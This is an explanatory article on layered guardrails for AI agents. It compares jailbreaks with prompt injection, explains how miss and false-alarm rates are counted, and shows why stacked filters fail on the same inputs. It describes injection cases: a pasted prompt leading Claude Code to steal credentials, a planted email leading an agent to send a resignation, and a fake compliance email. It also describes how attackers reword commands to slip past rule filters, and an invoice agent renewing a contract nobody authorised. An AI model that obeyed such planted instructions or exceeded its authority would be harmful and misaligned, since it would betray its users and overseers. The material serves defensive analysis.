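# Why layered guardrails in AI agents are bypassed, and how far vendors' safety claims are backed by tests

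## How guardrails in AI agents are layered, and what a safety claim asserts

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, browse the web, edit files or send messages. A guardrail is any mechanism that blocks, filters or limits what an AI system reads, writes or does. Companies that sell agents usually set several guardrails in sequence, so that one may catch what another misses. Engineers call this defense in depth, or layered guardrails. The companies publish figures on how well their layered guardrails work, and outside testers publish their own, which are often less favorable. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because "safe" covers several different claims and the tests behind those claims count different things.

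"AI agent" has no settled definition. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, provisionally describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, emphasizes self-direction. It counts a model as an agent when the model decides for itself how to reach the goal, repeatedly planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting until the task is finished or a person has to decide something. Such a system has four parts: the model, the harness (the software and standing instructions that run the loop), the tools, and the environment (the machine and network where the agent runs). Guardrails can be placed in any of these parts, but a weakness in one can undermine the protections in another. For example,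 a well-trained model is still open to attack if it has an overly permissive tool.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize a supplier's web page and then file a report on it in the company's records system.

The earliest guardrail is the model's training, which happens before the employee types anything. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and many also train it to give the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request priority over any text it finds on a web page. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* states that this kind of training shapes what the agent tends to do but doesn't change what it is able to do.

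An input filter may read the request when it arrives. The filter is usually a classifier, a model that labels an input, output or action as allowed or blocked. This request is harmless, so it passes. The agent then fetches the supplier's page, which a filter also has to read because a stranger wrote it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the layers Google built into its Chrome browser for this situation. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions and blocks actions based on content it has flagged. The design also includes a gating function that selects the sites relevant to the task, so that an advertisement embedded from an unrelated site never reaches the model. The first release had only a simpler version of this function.

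Next the agent proposes to file the report, and several guardrails apply. Permission rules determine which tools may run. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each action to run always, to need approval, or to stay blocked, so the agent might read the records system freely but need approval to write to it. A separate model may also judge the action. Chrome's version, the User Alignment Critic, checks only whether the proposed step serves the user's stated goal. It sees a description of the step but not the text of the page, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. It should allow the agent to file the report but not to send a copy to an unknown address. Chrome's agent is also meant to stop and ask the user before making purchases or payments or sending messages.

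If the action gets through all of that, containment still restricts what it can do, through limits enforced outside the model: a sandbox (a sealed-off area of a computer), restricted network access, or withheld credentials. The agent in the example might hold a key that opens only the records system, on a network that blocks every other destination. Anthropic's engineers point out that a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether the problem starts with the user, the model or an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum calls such limits deterministic, because the same rule applies every time. Classifiers and model training are probabilistic, so someone has to measure how often they work.

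An output filter may scan the summary before the employee sees it. Afterward, the provider can monitor the logs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists monitoring among the defenses because it lets a provider spot attacks, fix the weakness and ban accounts whose owners appear malicious. Monitoring often comes too late to protect the first victim, but it helps prevent repeat attacks.

Engineers often picture such a stack as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, formalizes the simplest version. The input filter gives the query a harm score *f*, and the output filter gives the model's response a score *g*. The user receives the response only if *f* < *s* and *g* < *t*, where *s* and *t* are thresholds the developer sets. A harmful request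 therefore has to get past the input filter, the model's own training and the output filter. How much protection the added layers provide depends on whether the holes line up, and NIST cautions that detectors may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

### Two attackers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the possible victims are other people. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for its user, and the user is often the victim. In the running example, a jailbreak would come from the employee, and an injection would come from whoever can edit the supplier's page.

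Prompt injection is possible because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Jailbreaking and prompt injection also require different access. A jailbreaker must be able to query the model, while an injector needs control over a document, email or page that the agent will later open, and may never use the product directly.

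Sources use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes often on the subject, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and he faulted an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* for classifying one under the other. The 2025 edition treats a jailbreak as a kind of "direct prompting attack". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves "prompt injection" for attacks by third parties, whereas the Frontier Model Forum uses the term for jailbreaks as well. The techniques also overlap, since a planted instruction can use jailbreaking methods. A reader who sees a figure for "prompt injection" should therefore check who the attacker was.

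The distinction matters because a layer that works against one attacker may be nearly useless against the other.

| Guardrail | Against a user seeking forbidden help | Against a third party hijacking the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches refusal of harmful requests | Teaches the model to rank outside text below the user's request |
| Input filter | Reads the user's messages | Has to read pages, emails and tool results |
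| Check on each action | Can block forbidden actions, but not a harmful answer in text | Compares the action with what the user asked for |
| Permission rules and confirmations | Weak if the attacker is the one who approves | The user can refuse a step nobody requested |
| Containment | Limits actions, but not a harmful answer in text | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach or send |
| Output filter | Looks for forbidden material | Can catch private data on its way out |
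| Account monitoring | Can lead to a ban on the attacker | The account belongs to the victim, so it mostly helps with detection and repair |

Filters have particular trouble catching prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble the persuasion fraudsters use on people, so detecting them is much like detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds. The employer expects some callers to fool the clerk, so it caps the refunds. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT checks when the agent is about to pass something it learned in the conversation to a third party, and either shows the user the information and asks for consent or blocks the transfer.

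Some attacks fall between categories. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classes this as direct injection because the instructions came through the user, even though the user was the victim. Defenses that check actions against the user's wishes therefore had no grounds to block it. According to Anthropic, only containment would have stopped the theft, by keeping the credential file out of Claude's reach and blocking the upload.

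### Counting failures

Three rates recur in the evidence. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The miss rate (false-negative rate) is the share of harmful inputs or actions that a guardrail lets through. The false alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless inputs or actions that it blocks.

A hypothetical test shows how far apart they can be. A tester asks an agent to summarize 1,000 web pages and file a report after each one. The tester has planted an instruction on 100 of the pages telling the agent to send the report to a stranger as well. The model ignores the instruction on 80 of those pages and tries to comply on the other 20. The action check blocks 18 of these attempts and allows 2. It also wrongly blocks 9 filings on the 900 clean pages.

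The check's miss rate is 2 in 20, or 10%. Its false alarm rate is 9 in 900, or 1%. The attack success rate against the whole agent is 2 in 100, or 2%, because the model's training had already stopped most of the attacks. Suppose the 100 planted pages were 20 different attacks, each tried five times, and the two successes came from different attacks. Then 10% of the attacks worked at least once, so counting by scenario gives a success rate five times as high as counting by attempt. McKenzie and colleagues count by scenario. They run an attack repeatedly on each harmful request, 40 times for one method, and score a success if any run gets through.

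Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because it applies to all ordinary traffic. If only one page in a thousand were hostile, this check would raise about ten false alarms for every thousand pages and catch, on average, fewer than one hostile page. Developers under pressure to reduce false alarms can make a filter more lenient, but that raises its miss rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same trade-off in a working product. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a filter could avoid all misses by blocking everything. To compare filters fairly, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted each pipeline until it refused 15% of harmless queries, a level they call impractically high for most uses and therefore generous to the defense.

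Each of these rates applies only to the attacks used to measure it. The invented test used a fixed test set, meaning attacks that are written beforehand and do not change in response to the defense. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. NIST warns that current evaluations may understate the weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

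### What a vendor may be claiming

A vendor who calls an agent safe may mean that it is safer than its previous version, a rival's product, or a person clicking "approve", or that it is safe against a stated attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes all four claims about a feature in which a classifier takes over most approvals.

The claim that a new version is safer than the previous one is the easiest to support, but also the weakest. The vendor runs the same attacks on both versions, with the same tools and settings. Google does something similar for Chrome. Parker explains that automated systems generate hostile test sites, and engineers use the attack success rate as feedback on each change. The comparison is misleading if developers tuned the new version on the test attacks, so a held-out set that they never see gives better evidence. It is also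 misleading if the attack writers worked only against the old version, because their attacks fit its weaknesses and may miss new ones. Even a sound comparison shows only relative improvement, since one attack in five still succeeds after the rate falls from 40% to 20%.

To support a claim that one product is safer than a rival's, both must be tested with the same tasks, tools, permission settings and number of attempts, and with equal effort spent attacking each. Attacks developed on one company's model will tend to make the other's look safer than it is. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was no rigorous, standardized way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that companies tested their own systems by their own methods without independent verification.

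When a safety claim compares a guardrail with human approval, its strength depends on how carefully the human reviews each action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. The approval rate alone does not show how often users missed dangerous actions, because most prompts concern harmless commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. Testing the claim requires people and the guardrail to judge the same mixture of dangerous and harmless actions, with the people about as busy and distracted as they are at work. Even then, a guardrail that outperforms a tired user could do worse than an attentive one. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action with care.

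None of these comparisons establishes that an agent is safe against a stated attacker. That claim starts from a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what access, knowledge, budget and goal they have. Whether the claim holds depends on these details. For example, an attacker who can see which filter blocked a request has an easier job than one who sees only a refusal, because they can work on the filters one at a time.

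Good claims of this type tend to be narrow. OpenAI offers "one specific guarantee" for its check on the links an agent opens, which is that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. It says the guarantee does not cover whether a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The check uses a rule that the agent may automatically fetch only addresses that are already publicly indexed. Outsiders can examine such a rule and look for errors in how the company built it. A classifier can't be checked this way, so the evidence has to come from people with the stated access and budget who try to get past it and report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

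## Theory: why stacked filters share their failures

Attacks that get past one filter tend to be well disguised, and the same disguise may work on the next filter too. People usually justify stacking filters by multiplying their miss rates. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the pair should miss 1%, and a third filter of the same quality should bring that down to 0.1%. This is right only if each filter does as well on the attacks that got past the earlier ones as it does on attacks in general, and there is usually little reason to expect that.

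### The joint miss rate

Let *m*₁(*x*) be the probability that the first filter misses a particular attack *x*, and *m*₂(*x*) the same for the second. Averaging each over all the attacks that arrive gives the ordinary miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Assume that for any one attack, whatever chance remains in the first filter's verdict has nothing to do with the chance in the second's. Both then miss *x* with probability *m*₁(*x*)*m*₂(*x*), and the pair's joint miss rate is the average of that product:

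joint miss rate = average of *m*₁(*x*)*m*₂(*x*) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂)

The covariance, Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂), is the average of (*m*₁(*x*) − *p*₁)(*m*₂(*x*) − *p*₂). It is positive when attacks that are harder than average for one filter also tend to be harder for the other, and negative when each filter is strong where the other is weak. Simply multiplying *p*₁ by *p*₂ is correct only when the covariance is zero.

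Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to catch and 10% are hard, and that each of two filters misses 2% of the easy attacks and 82% of the hard ones. Each filter's overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%, or 10%. The share of attacks that get past both is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% predicted by multiplying the overall rates. A third filter with the same weaknesses lowers the figure only to 5.5%. An attacker who sends only hard inputs gets past the original two filters 67% of the time. A vendor who tested each filter on the mixed set would still correctly report a 10% miss rate for each.

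Researchers often report a correlation instead of a covariance. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint rate as *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. In the example ρ is 0.64. With two 10% filters, the joint miss rate can lie anywhere from zero to 10%, and it cannot be worked out from the separate miss rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that layering adds no protection at the upper end. Below that, a second filter still helps because it stops some of what the first let through, but it may help much less than one would expect from its score alone.

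### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, which meant having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and using the majority result. The Airbus A310 already had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. Estimates of how much the method improved reliability assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

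John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published a full account in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program also had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

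Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so shared schooling does not explain the result. Some came from plausible mistakes that several programmers made independently. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but on a computer with limited precision, comparing cosines gives wrong answers in borderline cases. When the experimenters asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest,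 their answers were strikingly similar.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy was useless. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, the same data showed that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, though, were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The experiment undermined the practice of calculating a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts.

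A theoretical explanation already existed when these results appeared. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification. Let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*, which measures how difficult *x* is. Two programs drawn independently both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. Variance cannot be negative, so unless every input is equally difficult, independently drawn programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a second failure more likely.

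The effect can be very large when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which no program fails on 99% of inputs, and the rest vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. In the example they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

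Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all the programs as products of the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for two processes, such as different programming languages or testing methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, as in the formula for two filters. A covariance can be negative, so programs that are good at different things could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system, but they thought it reasonable to expect different methods to do better than a single one, provided the methods are equally reliable on their own. If one method is much worse, the pair can be less reliable than two programs built by the better method, even if the methods are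 very different.

The formulas also apply to filters because the logic is the same. Littlewood and colleagues' standard example is a nuclear plant with two safety channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The plant is in danger only if both channels fail on the same demand for a shutdown, just as an attack succeeds only if both filters miss it.

### When an opponent chooses the path

James Reason, of the University of Manchester, used the Swiss cheese model of layered defenses to explain how accidents happen when a hazard passes through several safeguards because their holes, random in size and position, line up. The model shows how several imperfect layers can be better than one. But randomly placed holes suggest that the layers fail independently, which Eckhardt and Lee gave reason to doubt. The model also leaves out attackers who search for the holes.

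The software models share that second limitation. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, they assume that demands come from a fixed, possibly unknown, distribution. Unlike a storm or a sensor fault, an attacker adapts after a failed attempt, and so decides which inputs enter the average. The relevant figure then moves away from the average of *m*₁(*x*)*m*₂(*x*) toward the value of that product on the best input the attacker can find.

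The two numbers can differ widely even when the filters are statistically independent. For each of the earlier filters, 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard, and the filter misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. Suppose these rates stay fixed and only the overlap between the filters' hard attacks varies.

| Overlap between the two filters' hard inputs | Joint miss rate on the mixed set | Success rate with the attacker's best input |
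|---|---|---|
| Complete: the same 10% of attacks | 6.8% | 67% |
| By chance: 1% of attacks are hard for both | 1% | 67% |
| None | 0.36% | 1.6% |

If the overlap is due to chance, the covariance is zero. A tester who used the mixed set would measure exactly the 1% that multiplication predicts and could fairly report that the filters fail independently. Yet an attacker who found one of the inputs that are hard for both would succeed two times in three. Diversity still helps, because such inputs are ten times rarer and may take longer to find. How much it helps depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. The attacker's best result stays low only when no input is hard for both filters, and a test on a fixed set of attacks cannot establish that, because the set may not include such inputs.

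Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore argue that a measure of diversity applies only to the particular stack, model and adversary tested. They advise treating an estimate made with a weak adversary as an upper limit.

### Why AI filters miss the same inputs

Many AI filters are language models themselves, and language models make similar mistakes, partly because some share a common ancestor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently based on a close relative of the other, did so 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A company that buys two filters under different brand names therefore can't be sure that they are really different.

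Separately built models also learn from much of the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but does not separate their effects. Some forecasts also looked as if the answers had been in the models' training data.

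Filters can also share a definition of harm. If two companies train classifiers on examples labeled under similar policies, both classifiers are likely to pass harmful content that neither policy covers, and adding a third trained the same way will not help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and check software, notes that however many models check a program against a specification, none of them wrote the specification or can question it. It also notes that vendors evaluate their models on common test suites. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyzes a related trade-off in conventional programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Similarly, two filter developers who tune against the same public collection of attacks could improve their scores while making their filters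 more likely to miss the same attacks.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more similar as their capabilities increased. Knight and Leveson suggested a possible reason decades earlier, which is that ordinary testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave those that come from the difficulty of the task itself. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both 2025 studies, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

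Errors on exam questions and forecasts are only indirect evidence about guardrails. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested guardrails directly on 560 agent actions that they should block, such as deleting a production database. Four language models judged whether to allow each action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Two of the models, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both models would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened for 5.2% of the actions.

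Yang converts such results into equivalent layers, the number of independent filters of the same average quality that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The two Claude judges were equivalent to 1.32 layers, while the pair in the worked example is equivalent to 1.17. Mixing vendors made little difference. Pairing a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with one from OpenAI or Anthropic gave 1.26 to 1.43 layers, while pairs of Anthropic judges gave 1.21 to 1.32.

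It is harder to say how much of this comes from similar filters and how much from attacks that would be hard for any filter to catch. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty run from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is scored and whether sending an action for review counts as catching it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate the two causes by putting seven jailbreak safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model, and attacking each safeguard separately on 100 harmful requests. Excluding one guard model that blocked nearly everything, successes against different safeguards had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the apparent overlap was present without any filter and is not strong evidence of shared blind spots.

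How hard it was to get the model to comply with each request accounted for 71% of the association between the safeguards' failures on Vicuna, but 34% on Llama 2, which refuses more readily. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all surrounded the same model, but concluded that their data did not require that explanation. Both models are old and small, so the percentages may not hold for current products. For a defender, replacing one of two filters may help if they fail together because they are alike, but if the cause is that some requests are hard for almost any filter to stop, the replacement may fail on those requests too.

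### When a different kind of layer helps

Yang's data support stacking layers that work differently. One layer in the study was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for suspicious patterns without using a language model. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than the two Claude judges did. But the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. Pairing the rules with a judge was equivalent to having between 1.80 and 2.13 layers.

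Adding the rules to a stack of judges also helped more than adding another judge. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted how many of the cases that all three missed would be caught by the rules or by the fourth judge. Across the four sets, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. If a request for human review counts as a catch, the totals are 31 and 21.

The result depends on certain conditions, the first being that each layer works well on its own. Developers had tuned the rules on one of Yang's three collections of actions and patched them after finding gaps with another. On the third, which covered cloud systems the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions. A layer that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. On another research team's collection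 of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap in failures between rules and judges was about midway between complete and what independence would produce. Even on the main data, Yang detected no correlation between rules and judges, but the sample was too small to show that there was none.

A layer also has to improve on inputs that the other layers miss. When Yang added a package of rules for cloud systems, the rules' own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the number of harmful actions that got past the rules and three judges together did not change, because the judges were already catching nearly everything the new rules caught. A layer that is less accurate on its own can therefore be the better addition if it catches what the others miss.

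Superficial variety is less reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which several AI models wrote versions of the same program. Combining different models reduced shared failures, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The improvement depended much more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the prompts. This suggests that using one model for two filters with differently worded instructions is a weak form of diversity.

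Diverse filters also raise more false alarms. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a harmless request fails if any one layer blocks it. Filters that block different harmless requests therefore block more in total than filters that block the same ones. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%. The assembled stack refused 83%, because some layers changed what the others received.

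Yang's actions also came from collections written in advance, and nobody tried to get around the guardrails. An attacker who knows the pattern-matching rules can easily reword a command until no pattern matches, and the stack then catches only what the judge behind the rules catches. In the formula, if *m*₂(*x*) is the same for every wording of an attack, its covariance with the other filter across those wordings is zero, and rewording doesn't help the attacker get past that layer. A network block that stops all traffic to unknown addresses comes close to this, because it doesn't examine the attacker's text. However, it gives no protection against an attack that needs only the addresses the agent is allowed to use.

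## Design analysis: what each layer in an agent can and cannot see

Attackers can't easily use text to get past a network block, because the block doesn't process their text. The agent's model has to process that text and can't reliably distinguish it from the user's instructions. The filters around the model also have gaps, which depend on what data their designers give them.

### Instructions and data in one stream

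When an agent opens a supplier's web page, the harness joins the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and the page into one text. The model then predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything in that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that this makes prompt injection a different kind of flaw from SQL injection, the database attack NIST compares it to.

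SQL injection has a proper fix because a database engine handles commands and stored values differently. In a parameterized query, the developer writes the command in advance, with blanks for the values. The engine treats whatever a visitor types into a blank as a value, never as a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had guarded against them. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted better defaults and methods, and the attacks are now rare.

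A language model has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterized SQL query, which the database always treats as data. Developers can train the model to rank the user's words above outside text, wrap outside text in tags, or search that text for planted instructions. Microsoft found that marking outside text makes injection harder. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they mark, and training only makes the model likely to respect them. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

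David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into misusing its access on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, designers should assume that anyone who can get text to the model may be able to use all its tools, and should limit the tools accordingly. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

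This was a change of position for the NCSC, which had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers that comparison dangerous.

OpenAI made a similar admission the same month in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its Atlas browser. The post compares prompt injection to online scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and says that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". In one demonstration, a model that OpenAI had trained to attack the agent planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive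 instead.

OpenAI's later statements change the emphasis but do not withdraw the admission. In March 2026 it wrote that filtering inputs is not enough and that designers should limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. That is progress against known attacks, but OpenAI presents it as a reason to build stronger automated attackers. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for an optional security setting, still calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem".

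In August 2026 the NCSC was still telling organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Because a model reads all its input as a single stream with no internal boundary, its resistance to attack cannot be guaranteed. Only testing can show how often attacks succeed, which could be one time in two or one in a million. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person does, though such a model may not be practical or affordable for every use. The lack of a boundary is therefore a strong reason to limit what an agent can do, but only weak evidence that a particular agent is easy to hijack.

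### What a filter is shown

An input filter can scan outside text, but it often lacks the facts needed to identify an attack. In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an attack that used an email resembling an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring. The email told the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system" and said the assistant had full authorization to do so. With one particular user request, the attack worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests. Because real offices send similar emails, detecting the fraud would require checking whether the compliance system was genuine and whether the sender had any authority over it, which can't be done from the email alone. OpenAI says that filters of this kind usually miss such fully developed attacks.

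A filter on actions can avoid hostile text altogether. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, for example, is never shown the web page. But the critic therefore has no information about where the idea for a step came from. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send its report to the contact named on the supplier's page, and the agent proposes an address. The address may belong to the real contact or come from a planted instruction, and the description of the action would look the same either way.

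If the designer also shows the page to the critic, the critic can check the address, but the attacker's text can then influence the critic too. As a compromise, ordinary software can record where each piece of data came from and give the critic only a label, such as "address taken from supplier's page", which contains no persuasive text. The label still doesn't show whether the page is trustworthy. It also doesn't help when the victim pastes in the hostile instruction, as in Anthropic's credential-theft exercise, because the label would correctly name the user as the source.

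### Harmless steps, harmful sequences

Many checks judge one action at a time, whether a person approves it or a classifier does, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But some harm comes only from a combination of actions. For example, an agent writing a report on a supplier might look up what the company pays rival suppliers, include those prices as a comparison, and save the report in the folder with earlier reports, which the supplier can open. Each step is routine, but together they reveal the rivals' prices to the supplier.

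Guardrails can fail without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. If the vendor and the amount are both within the rules, every component permits the payment. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do.

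A permission check that runs only at startup can also miss later changes. Joint guidance from six government cybersecurity agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, warns about systems that check permissions this way. In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on its earlier approvals, which may have been correct when the system gave them, and runs account-management functions that should require a new check for every request.

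OpenAI says its trained attacker could steer an agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated testing found simple failures, such as a single unintended tool call.

Judging the whole sequence of actions helps, but it has drawbacks. The judge must read a longer record, which may include the attacker's text. The harm may become visible only at the last step, after the agent has disclosed something it can't take back. A sequence can also run across several sessions or agents, so that no single log contains all of it. Developers can't review every combination in advance either. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring the order of use.

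OpenAI narrows the problem with source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. An attack needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. A designer who finds every route from source to sink can put a control at the sink without predicting every pretext an attacker might use. The method covers only the sinks the designer identifies, and a shared folder is easy to overlook.

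### The threshold

Even a filter that sees everything relevant needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks an action. Suppose a hypothetical filter screens 10,000 actions, 5 of them harmful. With a low threshold, it blocks 2% of the harmless actions and misses one harmful one. Raising the threshold reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.1%, but the filter then misses three harmful ones.

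| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 200 | about 10 |
| Share of blocked actions that are harmful | 2% | 17% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 97.99% | 99.87% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one stops two more harmful actions but interrupts about 190 more harmless ones, or about 95 for each additional harmful action stopped. If the agent takes 200 actions in a working day, its user gets about four false alarms a day at the low threshold and one a week at the high one.

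Vendors have good commercial reasons to choose the high threshold, and they also have a security reason. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push people toward less governed tools. Sending blocked actions to a person for review doesn't solve the problem, because at the low threshold about 50 of every 51 alerts would be false, and users who see many unnecessary prompts pay less attention to each one.

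The last row of the table shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety. The high threshold gets more decisions right but lets through three times as many harmful actions. Even a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.95% of the time, because so few actions are harmful.

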